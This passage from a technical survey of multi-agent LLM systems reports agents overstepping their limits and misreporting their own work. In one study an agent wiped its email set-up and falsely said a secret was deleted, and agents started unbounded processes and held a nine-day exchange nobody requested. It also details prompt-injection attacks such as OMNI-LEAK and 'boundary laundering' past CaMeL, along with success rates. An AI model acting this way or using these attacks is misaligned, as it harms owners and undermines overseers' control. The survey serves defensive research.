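Messages between agents leaked private information in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so attacks had little to do with the leaks. In a smaller test of four frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28–35%. The researchers attribute the gap to attacks in the main test, but their own breakdown contradicts this. They are also inconsistent about what counts as a leak. Their formula exempts the fields a task needs, while their table of definitions treats all the private data as off limits between agents. The 68.8% figure is therefore good evidence that agents overshare, but a poor estimate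 of how often a typical team does.

The leak rate depended heavily on the model. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Both are old models now, and larger teams may behave differently.

The figures for tool arguments and logs come from a sample of only 100 tasks per model. Agents passed unnecessary private data to tools in 62–86% of those tasks. Such data appeared in logs even more often, because logs also recorded the reasoning in which a model considered a fact and then left it out.

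Telling agents to protect privacy mostly affected what they told the user. In one set of tasks without attacks, such a prompt reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks inside the team only from 31% to 29%. In a separate test of 120 tasks, a prototype filter on messages and memory reduced leaks inside the team from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents lost data they needed.

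### From a public table to private records

OMNI-LEAK, the attack described earlier in which an instruction in a public table leads a database agent to a private one, allows a different comparison. Naik and colleagues tested ten versions of the planted text with five models and counted how many ordinary questions it took, on average, for one attack to succeed. The private data were employees' social security numbers. These are the results for the medium-sized database when the attacker didn't know its layout:

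| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator | With an orchestrator and an email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 450 | No success |

Only the first two set-ups are directly comparable. Without an email agent, the attacker tried to get the numbers copied into the public table, whereas in the last set-up the attacker tried to get them emailed out. Adding an orchestrator made leaks more frequent with both GPT-4.1 models and less frequent with Gemini. Figures of 250 or more rest on one or two successes, so they are weak evidence about o4-mini or Claude. By this measure, a team does not consistently leak more than a single agent.

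A strong orchestrator also failed to make up for a weak database agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini below it, an attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had reworded the planted instruction, so nothing suspicious reached the orchestrator.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one in 500 could expose the data within five days at a company of 100 people. That assumes each person asks one question a day that touches the planted entry, which makes the chance of at least one leak in five days 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%. Controls on what untrusted data can change may prevent this. In five trials by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the attack never succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL.

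### Facts that are harmless apart

The fourth kind of leak can occur even if every agent follows its rules. Suppose 40 people have accepted jobs, and one of them has asked for time off for medical treatment. An employee asks the database agent when that person starts, and it answers March 3. The employee then asks the messaging agent which department it told about the absence, and it answers data science. Five of the 40 start on March 3 and eight are joining data science, but only one is in both groups. Anyone with the list of new starters can now work out who asked for time off for medical treatment.

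*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested what can be learned by combining answers from agents that don't know what the others have said. In its 119 scenarios, each agent held one table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. Another agent, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned them one at a time and tried to combine their answers. Some combinations were harmful, and others were harmless and useful.

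Because the researchers gave the questioning agent a correct plan in advance, their results show how readily agents disclose the pieces of information, not how often an attacker would work out which pieces to combine. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful combinations that the agents blocked, and the second is the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
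|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimating what the questioner already knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| A vote among the agents, where one objection blocks the answer | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B let through 68.9% of the harmful combinations and the same share of the harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Gemini didn't distinguish between them either, but GPT-5 did better. When the models also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of the harmful combinations and Qwen3-32B blocked 29.8%.

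Voting gave the best balance for Gemini, but it requires the agents to share what each of them has been asked and has answered. This prevents one kind of leak by sending more of the internal messages that AgentLeak found to be full of private data, a drawback the table doesn't show. Someone also has to write the list of sensitive combinations, and the person who set up the applicant team may not have thought to include start dates and departments.

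### Helpfulness and withholding

An agent could avoid all leaks by revealing nothing, but then it would be useless. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured both leaks and usefulness on 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent searches a user's emails, chats and meeting notes and then writes to someone. It normally finds four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get, such as the worst price the user would accept in a negotiation.

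Leakage is the share of sensitive items the agent disclosed, violation is the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one, and conveyance is the share of needed items it delivered. Here are five of the nine models:

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
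| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

More helpful agents tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but left out almost half of what the recipient needed. However, GPT-4.1 delivered nearly as much needed information as Grok-3 with less than half the leakage, so some models are better at telling what the recipient needs from what should stay private.

Instructions to protect private information reduced violations, but they also reduced conveyance. A general warning to withhold sensitive information lowered GPT-5's violations from 27.8% to 21.3% and its conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to consider the sender, the recipient and each item in turn reduced violations almost as much, to 22.1%, while conveyance fell only to 84.9%. More reasoning effort helped only slightly, and the larger versions of GPT-4.1 both conveyed and leaked more than the smaller ones.

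When users pressed for thoroughness and listed sources to consult, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled and its conveyance fell. Fu and colleagues tested single agents, but an orchestrator could plausibly have the same effect on the agents below it. In the applicant team, the orchestrator asks the database agent for the "complete" applicant information, although Julie needs only a summary.

### When an agent works for several people

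A principal is a person or organisation an agent acts for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, uses "context leakage" to mean one principal's data appearing in another's context. For example, if a recruitment firm used one agent for two employers, the first employer's salary offer might appear in a reply to the second.

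Leaks have two causes, according to the framework. Developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably track what each user is allowed to know. Agents also hand work to each other in free text, which can include details that a fixed form would leave out. Giving each principal a separate context removes the first problem for data that only one principal should see. Separate contexts can't help when an agent has to negotiate between two principals, because the agent needs some information from one that it isn't allowed to share with the other.

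Mistakes between organisations are also harder to undo. A company can delete a stray message from its own systems, but to remove data from another company's, it has to rely on that company's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which work much more slowly than the agents that shared the data.

The framework's evidence for how common context leakage is comes from meeting summaries, where the rate is roughly 40% even with privacy instructions. The figure is from another test by Mireshghallah and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote 20 meeting transcripts in which three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party, and also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. A model had to summarise the meeting for everyone who attended, without revealing the secret.

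GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. InstructGPT, an older model, did so in only 9%, but it left out the public information in 64%, compared with 10% for GPT-4. A single model wrote each summary, without tools or other agents. GPT-4's rate is a 2023 result from 20 invented meetings, so it can't serve as an estimate for current models or for teams. The average can also mislead, because over ten attempts at each meeting, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings.

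### If no outsider reads the messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage. At the first, an agent shares more than the task needs, even if nobody outside the team ever reads the message. At the second, the extra copies make a later breach more likely. At the third, the data reaches someone with no right to it. Their figures mostly measure the first level, and they don't claim that every case is a breach.

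The objection holds for a team with one owner if everyone who can read its messages and logs is entitled to the data, the software deletes what the task no longer needs, and no unnecessary data enters a tool call or later answer. If the orchestrator receives a full record, uses three fields and discards the rest, the applicant has lost little privacy. The company may still breach European data protection law, which requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

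Logs often break the first two conditions. A health note that an agent needed for a few seconds may stay in a log for months, where engineers can read it while looking for a bug. Under contextual integrity, those engineers can be the wrong recipients even though they work for the company, because the applicant didn't share the health information for them to read.

If the agents run on another company's model, that vendor receives every internal message as part of a model call, and a monitoring service may receive a second copy. A contract can make this acceptable, but the privacy of the messages then depends on the vendor's conduct and security as well as the owner's.

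Later handoffs are the hardest to rule out in advance. Once a full record is in the orchestrator's context, the orchestrator can draw on it in any later message, including one prompted by a planted instruction. If the database agent had returned only names and experience, the orchestrator wouldn't have had the health note to send.

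## What people can see, approve and answer for

If an applicant's health note does get into the summary for Julie, a person can still remove it, provided the software lets someone review the message before it goes out.

### Where a person comes in

In AutoGen, people take part through the user proxy, whose input setting has three values. With "ALWAYS", the proxy prompts the person for input at every turn. With "TERMINATE", it does so only when the stop word or the reply limit is about to end the conversation. With "NEVER", the person writes the task and the agents carry it out without further input.

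Wu and colleagues used the "ALWAYS" setting to let a person help with hard mathematics problems, including some the agents could not solve alone. A person who takes part in the conversation can add ideas the agents lack, which someone who only approves or rejects actions cannot do.

The setting is weaker as a safety check. If the person skips their turn, the user proxy runs whatever code the assistant has written, so someone who presses Enter to get through a long conversation has in effect approved the code. It would be safer to treat a skipped turn as a refusal.

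Newer frameworks attach approval to an action instead of a turn. In Microsoft Agent Framework, a developer can mark a tool as requiring approval. When a model requests that tool, the run pauses and the application can show a person the tool's name and arguments. Unmarked tools run as usual.

| The person's part | What they can change | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the conversation | Any step, including the plan | Details in a long exchange |
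| Approver of certain actions | The marked actions | Harm done with unmarked tools, or by several harmless-looking actions together |
| Present at the start and end | The request, and whether to accept the result | Everything the team did in between |

### One approval in the applicant team

Suppose that the developer marks the email tool, and the manager asks the team to email Julie a summary of the applicants. Before the message goes out, the manager sees an address, the text and two buttons. The text lists three applicants with their experience, and it looks right. But the screen leaves out a good deal:

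- Where the address came from. The manager wrote only "Julie". The address could come from the staff directory, or from a line in an applicant's record saying that Julie has a new one.
- What the agents read before writing the text, and whether a stranger wrote any of it.
- Who is missing. A fourth applicant may have dropped out of the orchestrator's summary.
- What the team has already done with tools that need no approval.

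The manager could check the address by hand, but would first need a reason to doubt it. The software could show where the address came from only if it had kept a record of the source through every handoff.

An approver also judges one step at a time, and a harmful step can look sensible on its own. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test still scored the run as solved. A person asked to approve the deletion would probably have thought it was a routine clean-up.

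Asking people for approval more often doesn't necessarily help. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, 200 requests a day take 100 minutes, and a person with other work to do will be tempted to approve requests without checking them. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that this had happened, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. A company could test for it by occasionally inserting a request that people should reject and counting how many of these they approve.

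### Actions nobody asked for

Approval helps only if the developer has foreseen which actions need it. While developing Magentic-One in 2024, Fourney and colleagues found that a configuration mistake prevented their agents from logging in to a test website. The agents kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In a few other cases, agents tried to get help from people, for example by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because someone watching stopped them.

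In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on shared infrastructure communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

*Agents of Chaos*, a smaller study, shows in more detail how people lose track of what agents are doing. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, running four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, lasting memory, an email account and the ability to run any command on its own virtual machine. The agents talked with people and with each other on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them, and the paper describes eleven cases.

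In one case, an agent called Ash asked for approval and got it from the wrong person. A researcher who was not its owner had told it a secret by email and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It asked her to confirm, asked again, and went ahead. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. (The paper later says that Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server. By its own account, Ash wiped only the local set-up, which the owner had to reinstall.)

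An agent may also mistake someone else for its owner. In a channel where Ash had already interacted with a tester, the tester switched to the owner's display name, and Ash detected that the account number didn't match. When the tester used the same name in a new private channel, Ash accepted it, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the tester administrative access. An approval step that relied on display names would have the same weakness.

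Testers provoked both of those failures, but some agents also did more than testers asked. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When a tester told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep answering each other, they continued for at least nine days and designed an agent coordination protocol that nobody had requested. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the 20-message group chat in the earlier cost example, so it cost little. The larger problem was that a brief request had become a permanent process on the owner's server.

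In another case, a tester persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" stored in a document that the tester could still edit. Through later edits, the tester got Ash to remove people from the Discord server and to try to make other agents shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent, though no person had told it to.

People misread the agents too. An owner once saw two agents replying to each other, mistook the exchange for an endless loop and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

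The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a request that carried false signs of authority. Doug warned another agent, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it gives no failure rates. The agents had far broader permissions than a careful company would grant. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work alone. Shapira and colleagues judge that, on a six-level scale of autonomy, the agents took actions suited to level 4 with the understanding of level 2. An agent must reach level 3 to recognise that a situation is beyond it and hand control to a person. If that is right, developers should make the software trigger requests for approval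 rather than leave that decision to the agent.

### Finding the agent at fault

When a run fails, its owner needs to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

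Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Suppose an applicant's record contains a false address for Julie, and the messaging agent sends the summary there. The database agent returned the record as asked, so it arguably made no mistake. The orchestrator could have ignored the address, and the messaging agent could have refused to write to anyone outside the company. Either correction would have prevented the failure, so the orchestrator meets the definition because it acted first. But the owner might do better to fix the messaging agent, because that would also stop false addresses from other sources.

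Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When, some from Magentic-One and the rest from teams assembled by an algorithm. Three specialists spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. They tried giving it the whole record at once, and also showing it one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake.

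Reading the whole record worked best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while going step by step worked best for finding the step, with an average of 14.2%. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the method for finding the step was barely better than chance.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results on the same runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the judging model did not know the task's solution.

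| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole record at once | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Their method starts from the wrong answer and traces which step supplied the information behind it. It distinguishes the step that introduced an error from later ones that passed it on, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves. That leaves at most four candidates. A model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed, but nobody reruns the task to check.

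The main results still use GPT-4o, so the gain over 2025 comes from the method, not a newer model. The lead over the previous best method is less certain, because it amounts to two more correct steps across the 58 Magentic-One runs. The method still picks the wrong step in two thirds of those runs.

Newer models still have difficulty finding the first mistake in a long run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on long runs by single agents. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task did better than all six.

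Part of the problem may be the expectation that each failure has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 failed runs differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting in code. The paper attributes the low scores more to the benchmarks than to the models. When the researchers sampled a model's answers several times and accepted more than one explanation, the results matched the experts' reasoning well.

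That is an easier test, however, and a clearer definition can reduce disagreement. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Their annotators' agreement on the first mistake was fairly high (Cohen's kappa 0.73). The two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't establish how much of the disagreement was due to the definition.

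Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failure on purpose. *Who&When Pro*, a dataset described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 runs that failed only because researchers inserted an error. The cause is therefore known, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that can help a model find the error without analyzing what happened in the run. The audit also found that on another benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent scored the same as GPT-4.1 on one common measure.

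Individual verdicts are therefore too unreliable to settle who was to blame for a particular failure, but they are more useful when combined. In Zhang and colleagues' study, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, so a developer would know which agent to examine first.

### Who answers for harm

Even a correct verdict names only a piece of software, and an agent cannot compensate anyone. Responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations behind it, each of which controls a different part of the system:

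| Party | What it controls | A failure it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Framework maker | Default settings, such as whether agents can find each other | An agent recruits a more powerful one that nobody meant to connect |
| Model developer | How reliably the model ignores planted instructions | An agent obeys a line in an applicant's record |
| Deploying organisation | The choice of agents, data, permissions and approvals | A finance agent that only looks up invoices can also pay them |
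| Tool provider | The checks inside the tool | A tool server sends requests to any address it receives |
| User | The request, and any approvals | The manager approves a message to an address they had reason to doubt |

The table shows who could have prevented a failure. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on contracts and national law. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash reset its email, and list as candidates the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the makers of the framework and the developer of the model. They leave the question open and note that psychology, philosophy and law each approach it differently.

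The deploying organisation should usually be the first to answer for a mistake, because it alone chose that combination of agents, tools and data. It shouldn't be able to pass the blame to an employee just for clicking "approve". If the screen didn't show where Julie's address came from, the manager had little chance of catching the mistake.

This becomes harder when agents belong to different owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents and depends on the agreement for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. If an employer's agent negotiates with an applicant's, the employer can switch off its own agent, but it can't inspect the other agent's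 records or correct its instructions.

### What the guidance asks of teams

Several bodies have begun to publish voluntary guidance for organisations. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published a top-ten list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Two entries apply particularly to teams: insecure communication between agents, and failures that cascade from one to the next. The list has no legal force, though a customer could write it into a contract. Shapira and colleagues compared their cases with OWASP's separate list for language-model applications and found that five of its ten categories matched, including excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive information.

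NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities are agent identity, authorisation and security. In a team of agents, separate identities would let people see from a log which agent acted and for whom, instead of finding everything recorded under an administrator's name. But the announcement set no binding requirements. Shapira and colleagues also doubt whether current agents can support such standards, since a model has no reliable way to verify whose instructions it is reading.

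*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives more detailed advice, in a proposed framework for assessing agents. Two of its authors work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Under the framework, an organisation examines the components of each agent, the design of the whole system, and what the system can do without a person. The framework lists delegation to other agents as a capability with its own risks. It also calls for separate roles and access rights for each agent, and for records that let people trace how a result came about.

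The organisation then writes down each risk and matches it with technical controls, some of which the framework requires. In the applicant team, sending official messages outside the company would need stricter controls than looking up a record. The organisation should examine the design as well as the individual agents, because the team has the combined permissions of all its agents.

The framework is a research proposal, so even its "compulsory" controls apply only to organisations that adopt it. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain after an organisation has put several controls in place. They also criticise security-oriented frameworks, including an earlier OWASP paper on agents, because they rely heavily on human oversight and are hard for developers without security training to use.

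The Australian government funded *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, but the report states that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law, but Khoo and colleagues object that it sets out general principles without examining the specific technical measures an organisation would need.

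## Defences: permissions, separation and tracking where text came from

To try to stop a stranger's text from steering its agents, an organisation can train the model to ignore it, filter messages, or use ordinary software to limit what the agents do. Training and filtering make a hijack less likely. Software limits can rule out some hijacks, but a limit that works for each agent separately may fail once the agents pass text to each other.

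### Training models to resist

The short warning that stopped mind viruses from spreading relied entirely on the model's judgement. Adversarial training tries to improve that judgement by exposing a model to attacks while it is still learning. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its attacking model, against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. One round goes like this:

1. The software picks a task for a defender, a goal for GPT-Red (such as sending out a secret key) and a place for the attack, such as one search result.
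2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it.
3. The software rejects the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Both models learn from the result.

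In July 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on indirect injections against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

Even at that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. Some types of attack also work better than the average. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%.

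The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections. Agents that read web pages and email also face indirect ones, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no such attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

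Better training may not help with a handoff, however. The messaging agent receives the orchestrator's summary as a user message, and users may request emails. Even a model that respected message roles perfectly could still obey an applicant's planted instruction if the summary repeats it.

Ji and colleagues found a related weakness in SecAlign, which fine-tunes models to resist injection. Their attack joined a homeowner's request to read some messages with an attacker's command to open the front door. It remained practical against SecAlign, though they give no success rate.

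### Filters and signatures between agents

Software can also inspect each message before the next agent reads it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this defence and three others on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents, using 14 types of attack with 50 prepared texts for each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by attack route.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
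|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filter at each agent's boundary | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tools limited by job role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

According to the study, the four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But the table's rates for the combined defences, weighted by the number of attack types, average 3.2%. The same calculation reproduces the 31.2%, so the 4.2% may be a mistake.

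The figure for signed messages also needs caution, because a signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is safe. In the applicant team, the orchestrator would validly sign its instruction to the messaging agent even if the summary contained an applicant's planted text. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop to 2.8% to the difficulty of forging a signature, but that explanation doesn't account for genuine agents passing on poisoned text. The filter's result is also puzzling, because the filter inspected every message entering or leaving an agent, yet attacks through those messages succeeded as often as before.

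The study used three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among them, so it may overstate the danger to a typical team. But the researchers refined their attacks to get past the agents' prompts, not the four defences, so an attacker who adapted to the defences could succeed more often. The study doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected team completed. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of runs with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm.

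*SafeFlow* (2026) builds a graph of how text moved between agents and tools, then applies fixed rules to decide whether a risky action may go ahead. Part of the evidence for the graph comes from models' judgements, so their mistakes can still affect the decision.

### Permissions and permitted paths

The simplest limit outside the model is least privilege, giving each agent only the access its work requires. For example, if the applicant team only posts to Slack, the developer can remove the email tool.

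Isolation keeps parts of a system apart so that a fault in one can't freely affect another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries where this matters, including those between an agent and its tools and between one agent and another. For instance, a developer can run an agent's code in a sandbox where it can't reach the user's files. It is harder to isolate the messaging agent from the applicants' text, because its job is to send a summary of that text.

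Ji and colleagues propose mandatory access control, in which software enforces a central set of rules that the agents can't change. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool, agent and document store. A tool's labels include whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. As the agents run, SEAgent records in a graph which agents and tools have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policies and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

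A request for approval includes the path that the information took, which would give the manager some of the context missing from the approval screen described earlier.

The results depend heavily on the labels and policies. One of SEAgent's example policies blocks sensitive actions that follow from untrusted external content. If the developer labels the applicants' database as local because the company owns it, this policy won't apply. Another example blocks any email that follows from reading highly sensitive personal data. It would prevent an agent from following a planted instruction to email the records to a stranger, but it would also block an email to Julie that the manager had requested. It wouldn't stop a Slack message to the wrong person, and SEAgent allows any action that matches no policy.

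No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The evidence for teams of agents is much weaker. In a single worked example, SEAgent stopped an untrusted web agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door. Ji and colleagues also tested ordinary teamwork, but they left out the labels and policies, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would block legitimate work.

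*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes ControlValve, which sets limits for each task. Before the run, a model that sees only trusted information draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes plain-language conditions for each connection. During the run, software checks every action against the graph, and a second model judges whether the action meets the conditions.

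For Julie's summary, the graph could allow a database query followed by a Slack message, so the software would block an email. It would also block attacks in which a forged error report makes an orchestrator call a code-running agent, unless the task required that agent anyway. A Slack message to the wrong person would still fit the graph, so only the judging model could stop it. Villa and colleagues also warn that the first model may write rules that are too loose, which would leave a gap throughout the task.

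### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL also fixes the permitted steps in advance, but it prevents the model that plans them from ever seeing untrusted text. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. Suppose that a single agent had all the applicant team's tools. With CaMeL, it would handle the manager's request like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools.
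2. It writes a complete program that queries the table, has the records summarised and sends the summary to Julie on Slack.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the query and stores the records in a variable. The planning model doesn't see them.
4. A second, quarantined model reads the records and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can distort the summary but can't make this model send anything.
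5. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before it runs the Slack call, it can check that record against a security policy, such as a list of people who may receive applicants' data.

An agent has control-flow integrity if trusted information alone determines its plan, including every possible branch. CaMeL achieves this for a single agent because the program is fully written before any model reads an applicant's record, so the record can't add an email to the program.

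Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish this from data-flow security, which stops untrusted data from manipulating the values used in planned steps. CaMeL needs suitable policies to provide the latter. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had planted a different ID in that message. CaMeL followed the planned steps exactly and gave the attacker access. A policy that accepted IDs only from a trusted source could have prevented this.

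Simplified versions of these defences may offer much less protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a command gate that derived permissions only from the user's request, as CaMeL does, but omitted much of the rest of CaMeL. It also tested an adaptation of Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy. Neither clearly reduced attacks compared with no defence. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

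### How three protected agents fail together

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of the three agents in the applicant team its own CaMeL system, without security policies, and ran them all on GPT-5.2. They then planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The manager made the usual request for a Slack summary, and this happened:

1. The database agent ran its planned query and returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its planning model never saw them.
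2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records. The orchestrator's planning model had already written its program and didn't see them either.
3. The program inserted the summary into an instruction for the messaging agent, and the planted text went with it.
4. The messaging agent's planning model received all of this as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie on Slack and then emailed it to the attacker.

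The first two agents' plans were the same as in a run without an attack. The messaging agent also carried out its plan exactly, but the attacker had helped shape that plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, in which untrusted text becomes trusted because one agent passes it to the next as part of an instruction.

A policy on applicants' data might not have helped, because the messaging agent's interpreter no longer had a record that the summary came from the applicants' table. A rule that allowed only company email addresses would have stopped this email, because that rule doesn't depend on where the text came from.

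Running CaMeL on each agent stops some attacks on teams. For example, OMNI-LEAK needs the database agent to add a query of the private table, but under CaMeL that agent's planning model never reads the text containing that instruction.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues also consider teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the one at the top has a single parent that calls it as a tool and acts as its user. They prove that if such a team has at least two agents and at least one tool with untrusted output, the team lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property.

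The proof needs an assumption about how flexible the agents are, called the expressivity assumption. Calling another agent counts as using a tool, and the assumption has two parts:

- (i) For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
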